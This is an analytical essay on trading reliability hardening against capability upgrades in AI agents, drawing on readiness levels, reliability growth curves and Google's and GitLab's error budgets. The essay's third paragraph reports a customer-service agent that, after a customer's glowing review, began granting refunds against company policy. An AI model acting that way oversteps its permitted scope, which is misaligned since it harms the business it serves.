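# Reliability hardening versus capability upgrades in the development of AI systems

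## Reliability, capability and why they compete for effort

AI developers must divide limited effort between making a system do more and making what it already does more reliable. Engineers have faced the same choice with rockets, aircraft and web services. In AI, the choice matters most for agents, which are programs that use a language model and other software to carry out tasks over many steps. A person can decide not to act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent acts on its own errors, for example by editing a record or sending money.

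An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent checks who the customer is, finds the order, reads the shop's refund policy, works out the amount and pays it. A *capability upgrade* is a change that lets a system do new or harder tasks, such as arranging exchanges as well as refunds. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably a system does what it should already do, including when conditions vary. A reliable refund agent gives the same answer to the same request on different days, and it does not pay twice when the payment server is slow. *Hardening* is work that makes an existing system withstand faults, odd inputs and attack, and stay within its permitted scope, without adding new tasks. For the refund agent, this could mean adding a limit on the size of any refund and a check for earlier refunds on the same order.

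Permitted scope is easy to overlook. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes a customer-service agent that a customer talked into a refund. The customer then left a glowing review, and the agent began to grant refunds more freely, against company policy, although nobody had hacked it. Amla names no company and gives no figures, so this is more an illustration than evidence, but the failure is plausible, and a test of whether the agent can process a refund would not catch it.

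### What counts as reliable

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the definition of reliability that engineers use for machines. A system is reliable if it performs its intended function dependably, for a stated period and under stated operating conditions, and there is evidence that it does. To meet that standard, a claim such as "the agent gets 90% of refunds right" would also have to specify which customers, over how many weeks, and what counts as wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie would count a correct refund as a failure if the agent reached it by invalid reasoning, and would count it as a success when the agent notices that it lacks information and passes the case to a person.

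A success rate also does not show how an agent fails. Suppose two refund agents both succeed 90% of the time. If one always fails on foreign-currency orders, the shop can send those orders to its staff. If the other fails on a random tenth of all orders, the shop has to check every order or accept the losses. This is why Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, break reliability into consistency (does the agent behave the same way on repeated runs?), robustness (does it cope when conditions change?), predictability (does its stated confidence match its results?) and safety (how bad are its failures?). They treat all four as separate from capability, since a modest system can be very reliable within its limits. One of their two test suites simulates a customer-service desk that issues refunds, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common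 violation across the models they tried. They do not measure deliberate attacks, but hardening has to cover them, since some customers will try to get refunds they are not owed.

### What the two kinds of work compete for

Reliability and capability work compete most obviously for engineers' time. An engineer who spends March on duplicate-payment checks is not building exchanges that month. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its online services, lists this as one of two costs of reliability, along with the cost of spare machines. Sinch, which sells customer-messaging software, commissioned a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders. According to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, the survey found that 84% of AI engineering teams spend at least half their time on safety infrastructure. The figure deserves some discount because Sinch has a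 commercial interest in arguing, as it does, that communications infrastructure should supply much of this.

Reliability also competes with capability for computing power, because making a system reliable and demonstrating that it is reliable both take a lot of it. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 100 refunds, a tester needs about 300 independent test refunds in a row without a failure. For less than once in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000. Each run uses computing power that the developer could have used to train or test something new.

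Then there is release time. Google's engineers describe the usual quarrels: how long to test, how long to try a new version on a small share of users first, how far to harden the software against unexpected events. Too little testing brings embarrassing outages, and too much may lose the market. (Google eventually replaced much of this bargaining with a rule, the error budget, which fixes how much failure a service may have before feature releases stop.)

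Capability upgrades also force developers to repeat some of their reliability work. Pan, Hong and Xie point out that evidence about a system holds for the exact configuration tested. The 3,000 clean refunds, for example, are evidence about last month's agent. When a developer changes the model, the instructions or a connected tool, they need to test the affected parts again.

### How small failures add up

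If a task takes 100 steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. For a shorter task, such as a refund that takes ten steps, 99% per step gives roughly 90% of refunds right, and reaching 95% requires halving each step's failure rate.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task an agent can manage at a given level of reliability. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the whole task must succeed with probability *s*, the longest feasible task is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For an even chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% per step and about 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement of 0.9 percentage points per step makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

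Here one change serves both purposes. Making each step more dependable is reliability work, but if the system can then finish tasks ten times as long, it is also a capability upgrade. Capability upgrades can also improve reliability. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a simple running sum, with the plan and all the facts supplied, and found that larger models kept it correctly for many more turns. Letting a model write out its reasoning helped even more. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps in a single turn when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100.

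Many changes don't work this way. A ceiling on refunds makes the agent safer and slightly less able. A new model may handle harder complaints but still break a process that relied on the old model's behavior. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents in real businesses. They found that newer models could break agents' workflows, which forced teams to keep old models running alongside the new ones.

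The compounding calculation assumes that steps fail independently at a constant rate and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Neither assumption is quite true. Sinha and colleagues found that models without written-out reasoning made more errors when their context contained their own earlier errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. This pattern differs from random failures spread evenly over the steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law, which seems about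 right.

A developer can estimate how far a system is from being dependable by comparing the lengths of the tasks it completes at different success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. On that model, a task the agent completes 99% of the time must be about 70 times shorter than one it completes half the time. The measured gap is wider than the model predicts even at 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the tasks agents completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time, whereas a constant failure rate implies about three. In February 2026, Ord abandoned the model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the failure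 rate probably falls as a task proceeds.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, has since shown that success curves alone cannot establish whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. The curves pool easy tasks with hard ones. Agents still complete the easy ones among the long tasks, so success drops off slowly, and the failure rate appears to decline even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, but only under further assumptions. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty in the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. A developer who needs 99% reliability, like the refund shop, therefore has to measure at that level, which takes many test runs.

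### The choice in numbers

Suppose each successful task adds 1 to a system's value and each failure subtracts *L*. A system that attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 90% of them yields 90 − 10*L*. Its developer can do only one of two projects, which take equal effort. Extending the system to 120 tasks at the same success rate yields 108 − 12*L*, a gain of 18 − 2*L*. Raising success on the original tasks to 95% yields 95 − 5*L*, a gain of 5 + 5*L*. The gains are equal when *L* is 13/7, so improving reliability is the better choice when a failure subtracts more than about 1.9 times what a success adds.

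| Cost of a failure (*L*) | Gain from 20 more tasks | Gain from 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 5 |
| 1 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 |
| 9 | 0 | 50 |

When a failure is only a missed opportunity, adding tasks is clearly better than improving reliability. When each failure loses 9 units of value, the original system only breaks even, and 20 more tasks with the same success rate add nothing. The example also favors capability by assuming that the agent does equally well on new tasks, which are usually harder. If it succeeds at only 80% of them, improving reliability is better once each failure loses more than about 1.2 units.

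The decision therefore depends on the cost of failure, which people can badly underestimate. In an example from Google's chapter, a service with $1 million in revenue considers going from 99.9% to 99.99% availability. Google values the improvement at $900, because 0.09% more requests succeed. This calculation sets *L* at zero, meaning that a failed request loses its own revenue and does no other harm. That is reasonable for a search page but not for a refund desk. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars after its chatbot told a bereaved customer about a refund that did not exist, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Suppose a correct answer saves an airline five dollars of staff time. A failure like Air Canada's then wipes out the savings from about 160 correct answers. Even if only one wrong answer in a hundred ends so badly, it adds 1.6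 to the average *L*, which is most of the way to the threshold.

The model treats *L* as known, but *L* is an average over failures of very different sizes, and the rare large ones may not have happened yet. Google's engineers compare a contacts application that fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, and would shut the whole service down for the second fault. The model also ignores competitors. Customers may leave for a shop whose agent handles exchanges, in which case the 20 extra tasks are worth more than 18 − 2*L*.

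The model also does not cover what happens after release. A developer can cut short a run of failures by patching the software, which makes early release look less risky. But a patch does not bring back money that the agent has already paid out. Recovery can even add to the damage. Wang and colleagues note that when current agent frameworks restore an agent to an earlier saved state, the agent can repeat payments it has already made.

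### Why maturity changes the answer

A new system usually has few users, and people watch it closely. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that teams tend to release agents to their own staff first, where mistakes matter less and an expert is nearby. In their survey of deployed systems, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in. Human checking changes *L* directly. If a wrong refund costs 10 and a reviewer catches nine in ten of them before any money moves, the average failure costs 1, leaving aside the reviewer's wages, and the developer should add tasks. Without the reviewer, the same agent's average failure costs 10, and the developer should harden it instead. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable on its own.

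Reliability also matters more as a service gains users and as they come to depend on it. Misreading one line of refund policy costs far more across ten thousand customers than across ten, even if each wrong refund is the same size. Businesses that build their work around a service suffer when it stops. In 2006, Google set a lower availability target for YouTube than for its enterprise products because YouTube was still changing fast and new features mattered more. An outage in Google's office software, by contrast, was also an outage for every company that relied on it.

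Diminishing returns to hardening, however, favour capability work. Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. In *New Paper*, their summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect each further nine to be about as hard to reach as the last, and Google's engineers warn that the next increment may cost 100 times as much. Each nine also prevents fewer failures than the one before. In the example above, going from 90% to 99% is worth more than adding 20 tasks once *L* passes about 0.8, but going from 99% to 99.9% is worth more only once *L* passes about 17. Failures in a mature system therefore do more harm, but if its developers have done their work, fewer easily removed failures remain. Effort may need to move back to capability at some point, which a fixed rule of "features first, hardening later" doesn't allow for.

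The arithmetic depends on facts that have to come from elsewhere. Does greater capability also improve reliability, as it did when Sinha and colleagues tried larger models, or does reliability need separate work? When should developers shift effort from one to the other, given that they rarely know *L* until something has gone wrong? And how much do easy updates help if a developer can fix the agent the same day but can't recover the refunds it has already paid?

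## Stage models from space and weapons programmes, and their use for machine learning

Long before AI developers did, engineers on space and weapons programmes had to decide when to shift effort towards reliability. Many of them used a *stage model*, which divides development into phases, each with its own kind of work. A phase usually ends with a *release gate*, a test or review that a system must pass before it moves to the next phase or to users.

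### NASA's nine levels

The best-known stage model is NASA's scale of technology readiness levels. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised it in 1974. It had seven levels, which NASA says were not formally defined until 1989, and the agency adopted the present nine in the 1990s. Industry and other parts of the US government now use close variants.

Suppose engineers want a new kind of battery for a lunar lander. At level 1, researchers have published the basic chemistry. At level 2, someone has described a battery that could use it, but the idea is still speculative. At level 3, laboratory work shows that the critical part behaves as theory predicts. At level 4, a rough version works on the bench, and at level 5, a better one works in simulated lunar conditions. At level 6, engineers have a high-fidelity prototype that deals with the main problems of scale. At level 7, a prototype works in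 the environment where the battery will operate. At level 8, the finished battery has passed its qualification tests, and at level 9, it has worked on a real mission.

A technology moves up a level when its developers document the required evidence. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a table of definitions and exit criteria, level 1 requires a peer-reviewed publication and level 9 requires results from a mission. Most levels in between require test results that agree with predictions, which is a stricter standard than a successful demonstration. For example, the developers of a battery define the conditions it will face and predict its performance in them at level 4, then test those predictions at level 5.

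The table puts most software hardening at the later levels. A level 3 program has only enough functions to test the critical ideas. By level 7 it has all its key functions and the developers have removed most of the bugs. At level 8 they have debugged it thoroughly and finished the documentation. An AI developer who followed the table would build capability until about level 6 and then focus on reliability.

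However, the scale grades only how realistic the conditions were in which a technology worked, and sets no maximum failure rate. A battery could reach level 9 after one successful mission, and a refund agent after one good week with real customers. The conditions are also defined inconsistently in places. NASA defines level 6 as a demonstration in an "operational" environment, but the accompanying hardware description requires only a "relevant" one. For a refund agent, this could determine whether the demonstration needs real customers or can use simulated ones.

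### A version for machine learning

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted the scale for AI in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, with levels from 0 to 9. They consider NASA's full process overkill for most software, but they also think ordinary machine learning practice is too hasty, because teams often take a pretrained model, fine-tune it and deploy it with little engineering in between.

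| Level | Work | Who does it | What reviewers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 First principles | Reading, mathematics, ideas | Researchers | Is the idea sound, and possibly useful? |
| 1 Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample data | Researchers | Are the experiments rigorous? |
| 2 Proof of principle | Trials in simulated conditions | Researchers | Do the results support the claims, and can others reproduce them? |
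| 3 System development | Cleaner code, with tests and interfaces | Mostly AI research engineers | Is the software sound, with version control for models and data? |
| 4 Proof of concept | Demonstration on real data | Product engineers join the researchers | Is it useful in a real application? Are the data good enough and secure? |
| 5 Capability | Turning the model into a module of a larger application | An interdisciplinary group | Has it passed every research-stage check? Do all parties agree on the product requirements? |
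| 6 Application development | Product-quality code, hardened for the target uses | Software and applied AI engineers, product managers, designers | Does the code meet the requirements, including legal ones? |
| 7 Integration | Connecting it to existing systems | Infrastructure and applied AI engineers, with quality assurance | Are the data pipelines and test suites adequate? |
| 8 Flight-ready | Trials on live data or a small share of users | The same engineers, with quality assurance | Is there evidence for every requirement? Deploy or not, and when? |
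| 9 Deployment | Monitoring, maintenance, updates | Maintenance engineers, with quality assurance | At regular intervals: should any part go back a level? |

Lavin and colleagues deliberately delay hardening. At level 1 they accept hacky code and discourage full test coverage, because the aim is to get through experiments quickly. Teams still prepare for hardening well before they do it. They number the versions of their code, models and data from level 1, and at level 2 they write down requirements and a way to check each one. A team building a refund agent could ignore slow payment servers for a long time, but by level 5 it would have to define what counts as a wrong refund.

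Each requirement also has a risk score, equal to the probability of failure times the component's value on a scale of 1 to 10. This is a cruder version of the cost-of-failure calculation in the previous section, and the team has to guess both numbers.

Projects can also move down the scale, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. Sometimes engineers find a technical gap when they connect the parts, and return one part to research. Reviewers can also send a component back at a gate, often because money or priorities have shifted. If a team changes any component of a deployed system, that component must go back to level 7 or earlier and pass the gates again.

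Only the affected component moves down, but the whole system takes the level of its least mature part. A refund agent at level 9 that gains an exchange module at level 4 therefore becomes a level 4 system. Under this rule, a capability upgrade usually lowers a mature system's rating until the new part reaches the same level.

One of the worked examples is a NASA project that uses hundreds of security cameras to look for meteors. Scientists used to collect hard disks of footage, work out the path of each streak of light, and classify it as a meteor or something else, such as a plane. In 2017 a team set out to automate this work. At level 1 it studied what else shows up in the night sky, including the eyes of cats looking into the cameras. At levels 2 and 3 it built a rough version of the whole pipeline, which it then improved part by part. At level 4 a panel of engineers, scientists and product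 managers helped it deal with unbalanced data, and at level 5 a public website let users check the model's predictions.

At level 8, shortly before release, the team tried a technique for learning from the project's large store of unlabelled footage. Scores on the deployment tests rose slightly, but the team sent the feature back to level 7 and kept it for the next version so that the rest of the project could stay on schedule. The feature was meant to make the classifier more robust, so the release gate delayed a reliability improvement. This seems right to me as an engineering rule, because a late change can introduce faults even when it is meant to remove them.

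After release, the team kept meeting new conditions, such as fireflies that showed up as false meteors at stations in Australia and New Zealand. Lavin and colleagues credit their framework with much of the project's success. But they designed the framework themselves and do not compare the project with similar ones that did without it, so the example is more useful for showing how the framework is applied than as evidence that it works.

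### Ready for what?

Recent critics mostly accept the idea of levels but doubt that NASA's scale can describe an AI system. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, point out that NASA designed the scale for deterministic hardware and software, whereas an AI system that passes in the laboratory may degrade unpredictably in use. They merge three AI scales into one with nine levels. A known gap, such as doubt about the legal right to use the data, caps a system's level even if it tests well. Level 9 requires monitoring and a defined process for retraining or feedback, so a launched system without monitoring stays at level 8. This requirement improves on NASA's table, because a developer can reach the top level only by continuing to work on reliability.

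Vasquez and colleagues also rate each system at the breadth its developers claim for it. If a shop has good evidence on refunds but describes its agent as a general customer-service agent, it gets the lower level that the evidence supports for the broad claim. The rule draws on work for the European Commission in which only narrow AI applications reached high readiness. General-purpose assistants have since come into everyday use, so a literal reading of NASA's table would put them at level 9. A shop could learn very little from that level about whether one of them can handle its refunds.

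Other proposals add criteria to readiness levels. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes five for military AI: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. Vasquez and colleagues cite case studies in which systems at level 9 on NASA's scale scored as low as 1 on a scale that counts such risks. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) objects that readiness levels rate the technology but not the institution that will use it. For example, a shop could buy a proven refund agent but have no staff to handle the cases it passes on. These additions would catch real failures, but a single low score would no longer show whether the model, the data or the staff needed work.

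### Test, analyse and fix

Readiness levels record where a system has worked. Weapons engineers also need to know how often it fails and how quickly its reliability is improving. The US Department of Defense's traditional method for improving reliability is *test, analyse and fix*, which the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) examines. Engineers run the system until something fails, trace the failure to its root cause and change the design. They then test again to check that the fix works and has not introduced a new fault. The resulting fall in the failure rate is called *reliability growth*. Gains are usually largest at the start because the most frequent faults turn up first.

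In 1964 Duane noticed a pattern in this growth while tracking tests of aircraft accessories. The total number of failures, plotted against total test time with logarithmic scales on both axes, lay close to a straight line. The line corresponds to an average failure rate so far of *k* × *t*^(−α), where *t* is total test time, *k* is a constant and α is the growth exponent. Jones's *The abcd Reliability Growth Model* gives 0.2 to 0.6 as the usual range for α.

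Crow gave the curve a statistical basis in the 1970s, and the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularized it, hence the name Crow-AMSAA. The model treats failures as random events whose expected number by time *t* is λ*t*^β. The derivative, λβ*t*^(β−1), is the failure intensity, or the rate of failures at time *t*. The parameter λ sets the scale and β, which equals 1 − α, sets the trend. The system is improving if β is below 1 and getting worse if it is above 1. The mean time between failures is one divided by the intensity, so it is proportional to *t*^α.

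With a growth exponent of 0.4, ten times the test time multiplies the mean time between failures by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Doubling the mean time between failures takes 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7 times the test time. Small differences in the exponent matter a great deal:

| Growth exponent (α) | Improvement from 10 times the testing | Testing needed to double time between failures | Testing needed to raise it tenfold |
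|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6-fold | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5-fold | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| 0.6 | 4.0-fold | 3.2 times | 46 times |

The last column is roughly the price of one more nine. Suppose a refund agent fails 40 times in its first 1,000 test refunds and has a growth exponent of 0.4. Its current failure rate is 0.6 times the average so far, or 2.4%, which is one failure in about 42 refunds. After 10,000 test refunds it would fail about once in 105. To reach one in 1,000, the shop would need about 2.8 million, nearly a thousand times the 3,000 or so clean tests that would confirm such a rate once the agent had reached it. (When to stop and release is a separate problem, which depends on the cost of a later fix.)

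The curve can also be misleading. Jones reanalysed a set of 56 failures that Crow had used as an illustration. Duane's graphical method gives a growth exponent of 0.283, while Crow's statistical formula gives 0.073 on the same data. Doubling the time between failures would take about 12 times as much testing by the first estimate and about 13,000 times as much by the second. Jones argues that in many cases the failure rate falls quickly and then stops falling. Across 14 data sets from military handbooks, the final rate averaged 14% of the initial one. That average is rough, since the initial rate in the largest set rests on a single early failure, but a plateau is at least as plausible as endless improvement.

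The National Research Council is also wary of long forecasts. It accepts the models for planning tests and, with checks on their assumptions, for tracking progress, but not for predicting when a system will reach its target unless someone has validated them for that purpose. The models generally assume that only the fixes change between tests. If engineers test a system in the cold, fix what breaks and then test it in the heat, its measured reliability may fall even though it has fewer faults. Adding functions can have the same effect. A shop that extends its refund agent to handle exchanges halfway through testing should expect the failure rate to rise for a while.

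### What it cost to leave reliability until late

Between 2006 and 2011 the Pentagon's testing office reported to Congress on 52 major systems. The National Research Council found that half of them missed their reliability thresholds, yet all 52 passed the release gate and went on to full production.

In the F-22A fighter programme, for example, the government carried most of the financial risk and chose to spend development resources mainly on requirements other than reliability. After the aircraft had been in production for seven years, the Air Force had to budget an unplanned $400 million to fix quality problems and help it meet its basic reliability requirements. The National Research Council also cites an estimate by the Pentagon's head of testing that increasing the mean time to failure of one Seahawk helicopter model by 2.4 hours would have saved $592 million over 20 years.

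Late work costs more because engineers have to change a design that is already largely fixed, and the changes often cause new problems. The panel traced most shortfalls in operation to shortfalls in the earliest development tests. It agreed with an earlier Pentagon advisory board that no amount of testing makes up for neglecting reliability in the design. The growth curve helps explain why. If a better design made the refund agent fail a quarter as often from the start, the agent would reach one failure in 1,000 after about 88,000 test refunds instead of 2.8 million.

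The panel held that a weapon's ability to do its job rightly takes precedence over reliability, since a weapon that cannot do its job is useless even if it never breaks down, but that the Pentagon had taken this priority too far. Its recommendations include making reliability a mandatory contract requirement, protecting the funding for it, and requiring contractors to supply test evidence before they deliver prototypes.

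These findings apply only partly to AI. The panel did not compare programmes that dealt with reliability early with matched programmes that dealt with it late, and rebuilding aircraft costs far more than patching software. The failure of the gate seems more general. If developers know that a system will ship whatever its test results, the gate gives them little reason to move effort into reliability.

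### Phases of products and organizations

Some software engineers give nearly the opposite advice about early work. Kent Beck's *The Product Development Triathlon* (2016) divides product development into three phases. In *explore*, a team runs many cheap experiments to find something people want, and hardening an experiment nobody wants wastes effort. In *expand*, one experiment has taken off and the team removes each bottleneck just before it becomes fatal. In *extract*, growth is predictable and the team works on cost and profit. Beck's *Canon 3X* gives the main risk in each phase, in order: nobody cares about the product, it cannot scale, or it cannot last.

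Beck and the National Research Council disagree less than they seem to, because they address different stages of development. By the time a weapons contract exists, the buyer has already decided what to build, so most of the exploration is over. An early software experiment, however, will probably be discarded. Lavin and colleagues take a sensible middle course: they allow rough code while a team explores but ask for written requirements early. The danger is that a team does not notice when a phase has ended, which Beck compares to trying to swim on a bicycle.

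Google engineers describe a case of this in an article published through USENIX, a computing association. A team concentrated on adding features and users until its product suddenly became popular. Much of the code then needed rewriting, and the team took years to reach even the second of the article's five phases of organizational maturity. In the *absent* phase, reliability is secondary, which suits a prototype. A *reactive* organization responds to outages, which may be enough before launch or for a stable product in long-term maintenance. A *proactive* organization looks for risks in advance, which the engineers recommend for most services. A *strategic* organization removes whole classes of risk through its architecture, and a *visionary* one also leads others.

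Moving from absent to reactive is estimated to take months to a year, moving from there to proactive at least two years, and reaching strategic two or more again. These estimates come from experience at one company, and the survey covered only 25 teams. But if they are even roughly right, a developer cannot wait until failures become expensive to switch to reliability, and has to start changing the organization while the product still seems to need features most.

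### When a new model restarts the curve

The main objection to using stage models for AI is that they assume a fairly stable design. Developers of AI agents may replace the underlying model, which provides most of an agent's capability, long before they have finished removing its faults. The National Research Council treats a major redesign as essentially a new reliability growth programme. Jones similarly notes that a redesign can raise the reliability a system eventually reaches while adding new faults for engineers to remove. Both have hardware in mind, but the problem may be worse in machine learning. Lavin and colleagues cite the principle that "changing anything changes everything", because the parts of a learned system depend on each other in ways that make it difficult to change one without affecting others.

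The growth curve gives a rough idea of how much retesting a new model requires. The refund agent fails once in 105 refunds after 10,000 tests. If the shop installs a new model that starts the same curve from the beginning, the new agent needs another 10,000 tests to match that rate. If it fails half as often at every point on the curve, it needs about 1,770 tests, and if it fails a fifth as often, about 180.

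Restarting is therefore not always a loss. If new models start out no more reliable than the old ones, a shop that changes models every 1,000 refunds never does better than one failure in 42. But if each new model halves the failure rate, changing models doubles the time between failures after 1,000 tests, while continuing to fix the old agent would take about 4,700 more tests to double it. The objection is strongest when new models can do more but are no more dependable at the old tasks, which has to be checked by measurement.

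The usual reply is that a new model makes old test results obsolete, but the tests can still be used. Lavin and colleagues recommend a "golden dataset", a fixed set of cases on which a team compares each model with its successors. The refund shop's first 10,000 tests would have produced about 160 failures. If the shop kept those cases, it could run them all on a new model in an afternoon and find any failures that recur. A team can also keep its monitoring and its practice of running a new model on live requests without acting on its answers. This is why Lavin and colleagues can send a changed component back to level 7 and not necessarily to level 0.

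The reply is sound but incomplete. Testing on old cases mostly finds faults that are already known, and a new model may fail on requests that nobody saved because its predecessor handled them easily. Finding those faults takes new testing. Carmakers face a similar difficulty when they update a car's software.

Hardening lasts longer when it is outside the model. A refund limit or duplicate check in the payment software works whichever model made the request, but instructions that the shop has tuned to one model's behaviour may be useless with the next. A developer that expects to change models within months should therefore put more of its hardening effort into limits, interfaces and tests, and less into correcting the current model's quirks.

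## Google's error budget: a rule for switching from features to reliability

Stage models give little guidance once a system is in daily use and its developers keep adding to it. Google's rule for that situation is the error budget, a limit on failure that it adopted to settle a conflict between two groups of engineers. Google judged product developers largely on how quickly they shipped, and site reliability engineers, who keep services running, on how rarely things broke. The groups usually reached an informal balance, but Google concedes that they could rarely prove it was the best one rather than just the result of who negotiated better.

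### How the budget works

Engineers first choose how to measure the service's reliability. Google usually uses the share of requests that succeed rather than the share of time that the service is up, because a service that runs in data centres around the world is nearly always up somewhere. Product managers then set a target, called a service level objective, and the error budget is 100% minus that target. A monitoring system tracks failures, and developers may release new versions as long as some of the budget remains. When the budget runs out, they stop releasing features and put more work into reliability.

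Over 30 days (43,200 minutes), a target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of failure. A bad release that takes the service down for 13 minutes uses about 30% of that. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, counts requests instead of minutes. With a 99.9% target, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

| Target | Failure allowed in 30 days | Failures allowed per million requests |
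|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.95% | 21.6 minutes | 500 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 100 |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 10 |

The budget also changes what developers want. While plenty of it remains, they can take risks. When it is nearly gone, they have their own reason to ask for more testing, because one more bad release could delay a launch they want. This works only if the reliability engineers have the power to stop a launch. The Pentagon's testers apparently did not have that power when all 52 weapons systems went on to full production.

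Teams can slow releases or return users to an earlier version when the budget runs low, before it reaches zero. Google Cloud (2018) describes a full freeze as a last resort and suggests milder steps, such as an explicit agreement to move some engineering time from features to reliability.

### Why the target is below 100%

Google rejects 100% reliability as a target partly because one more increment of reliability can raise the cost a hundredfold. Users may also not notice the improvement. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time would see about 1,010 failures in 100,000 requests to a service that is 99.99% reliable, and about 1,001 if the service were 99.999% reliable. Google has measured the typical error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, and a service's own failures are hard to distinguish from those errors if they are rarer.

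A perfect record would also require developers to stop changing the service. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, but Google's *Implementing SLOs* warns that a service that never changes will eventually lose its customers.

Google therefore treats the reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum. A team that beats it by a wide margin has probably passed up chances to add features. The rule has an advantage over "features first, hardening later" because it lets teams return to capability work when a service is doing well.

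The argument about phones only partly applies to AI agents. A customer who cannot reach the refund agent may blame the network and try again, but a poor connection cannot explain a refund of the wrong amount. An agent may therefore need a higher target for correct refunds than for answering at all.

### The terms of Google's sample policy

Thurgood's policy covers an imaginary game service that releases new server code every day. If the service has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent class of bug until the service is back within its target. Taken literally, this policy halts even ordinary reliability improvements.

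The freeze applies whatever caused the failures, but the cause affects what the engineers work on during it. They must work on reliability if their own code or procedures used up the budget, or if a review shows that they could make the service less dependent on another one. They may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network problem, or a service run by another team that has already frozen its own releases. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires a written review with at least one urgent repair. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation or what the policy requires.

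The length of a freeze can depend more on when the outage happened than on when engineers fixed it, because the four-week window moves forward each day. A 99.9% target allows about 40 minutes of failure in four weeks. After a one-hour outage, the service stays over budget until that outage is about four weeks old, even if engineers fixed the cause the same day. The wait is more useful when nobody has found the cause. In one of Google Cloud's worked scenarios, engineers use the time to build other defences, and can justify new releases once the outage has left the window.

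### What GitLab changed

GitLab, which runs a platform where programmers store, test and release code, has adapted the rule and publishes much of the detail. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* sets a target of 99.95%, which allows about 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. Each product team gets this allowance for the features it owns, regardless of team size or feature complexity. A team that exceeds the allowance must commit to reliability improvements and put them ahead of feature work. If it exceeds the allowance three months in a row, it may face further restrictions on features.

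GitLab therefore reserves its freeze for severe incidents instead of freezing releases automatically when a budget runs out. GitLab's *Engineering* describes a "feature change lock" for incidents in either of the two highest severity grades. The responsible team pauses feature work for about ten business days and works only on reliability. Security work continues, and only a vice-president of engineering can approve an exception.

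GitLab's *2026-01* (2026), a monthly error budget report, listed 26 teams within budget and six over it, along with some code that no team owned. The worst of the six, the seat management team, had 98.97% availability, so its failure rate was about 20 times the allowed rate. One more team had an exception. Later in the year, GitLab's *Add Pipeline Execution error budget exception* (2026) proposed a temporary target of 99.9% for another team, which would double its budget, because an estimated 50–60% of the budget it used was due to queues on customers' own machines.

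That request seems fair, but it shows that people still bargain under a budget, now over targets and exceptions instead of individual releases. Google likewise allows a team that is struggling to launch features to loosen its target. This is still an improvement, because people have to argue about the target openly and usually before they know which release it will block. Neither company compares services that have a budget with similar ones that don't, so the case for the rule rests on its logic and on engineers' experience with it.

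### A budget for wrong answers

An AI system can respond to every request and still give worse answers than it did last month. The quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, fell in 2026 before the company detected the problem. GitLab's budget counts server errors, crashed jobs and slow responses, so a chatbot's prompt but false answers would not count against it. An AI agent that handles refunds would need a second budget that counts wrong refunds.

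Even in ordinary software, whether a team meets its reliability target can depend on what is measured. In the January report, GitLab's code review team exactly met its 99.95% target when GitLab counted all the team's requests. On a trial measure of one user task, creating a proposal to change code, the figure was 98.55%, so the failure rate was 29 times what the target allowed.

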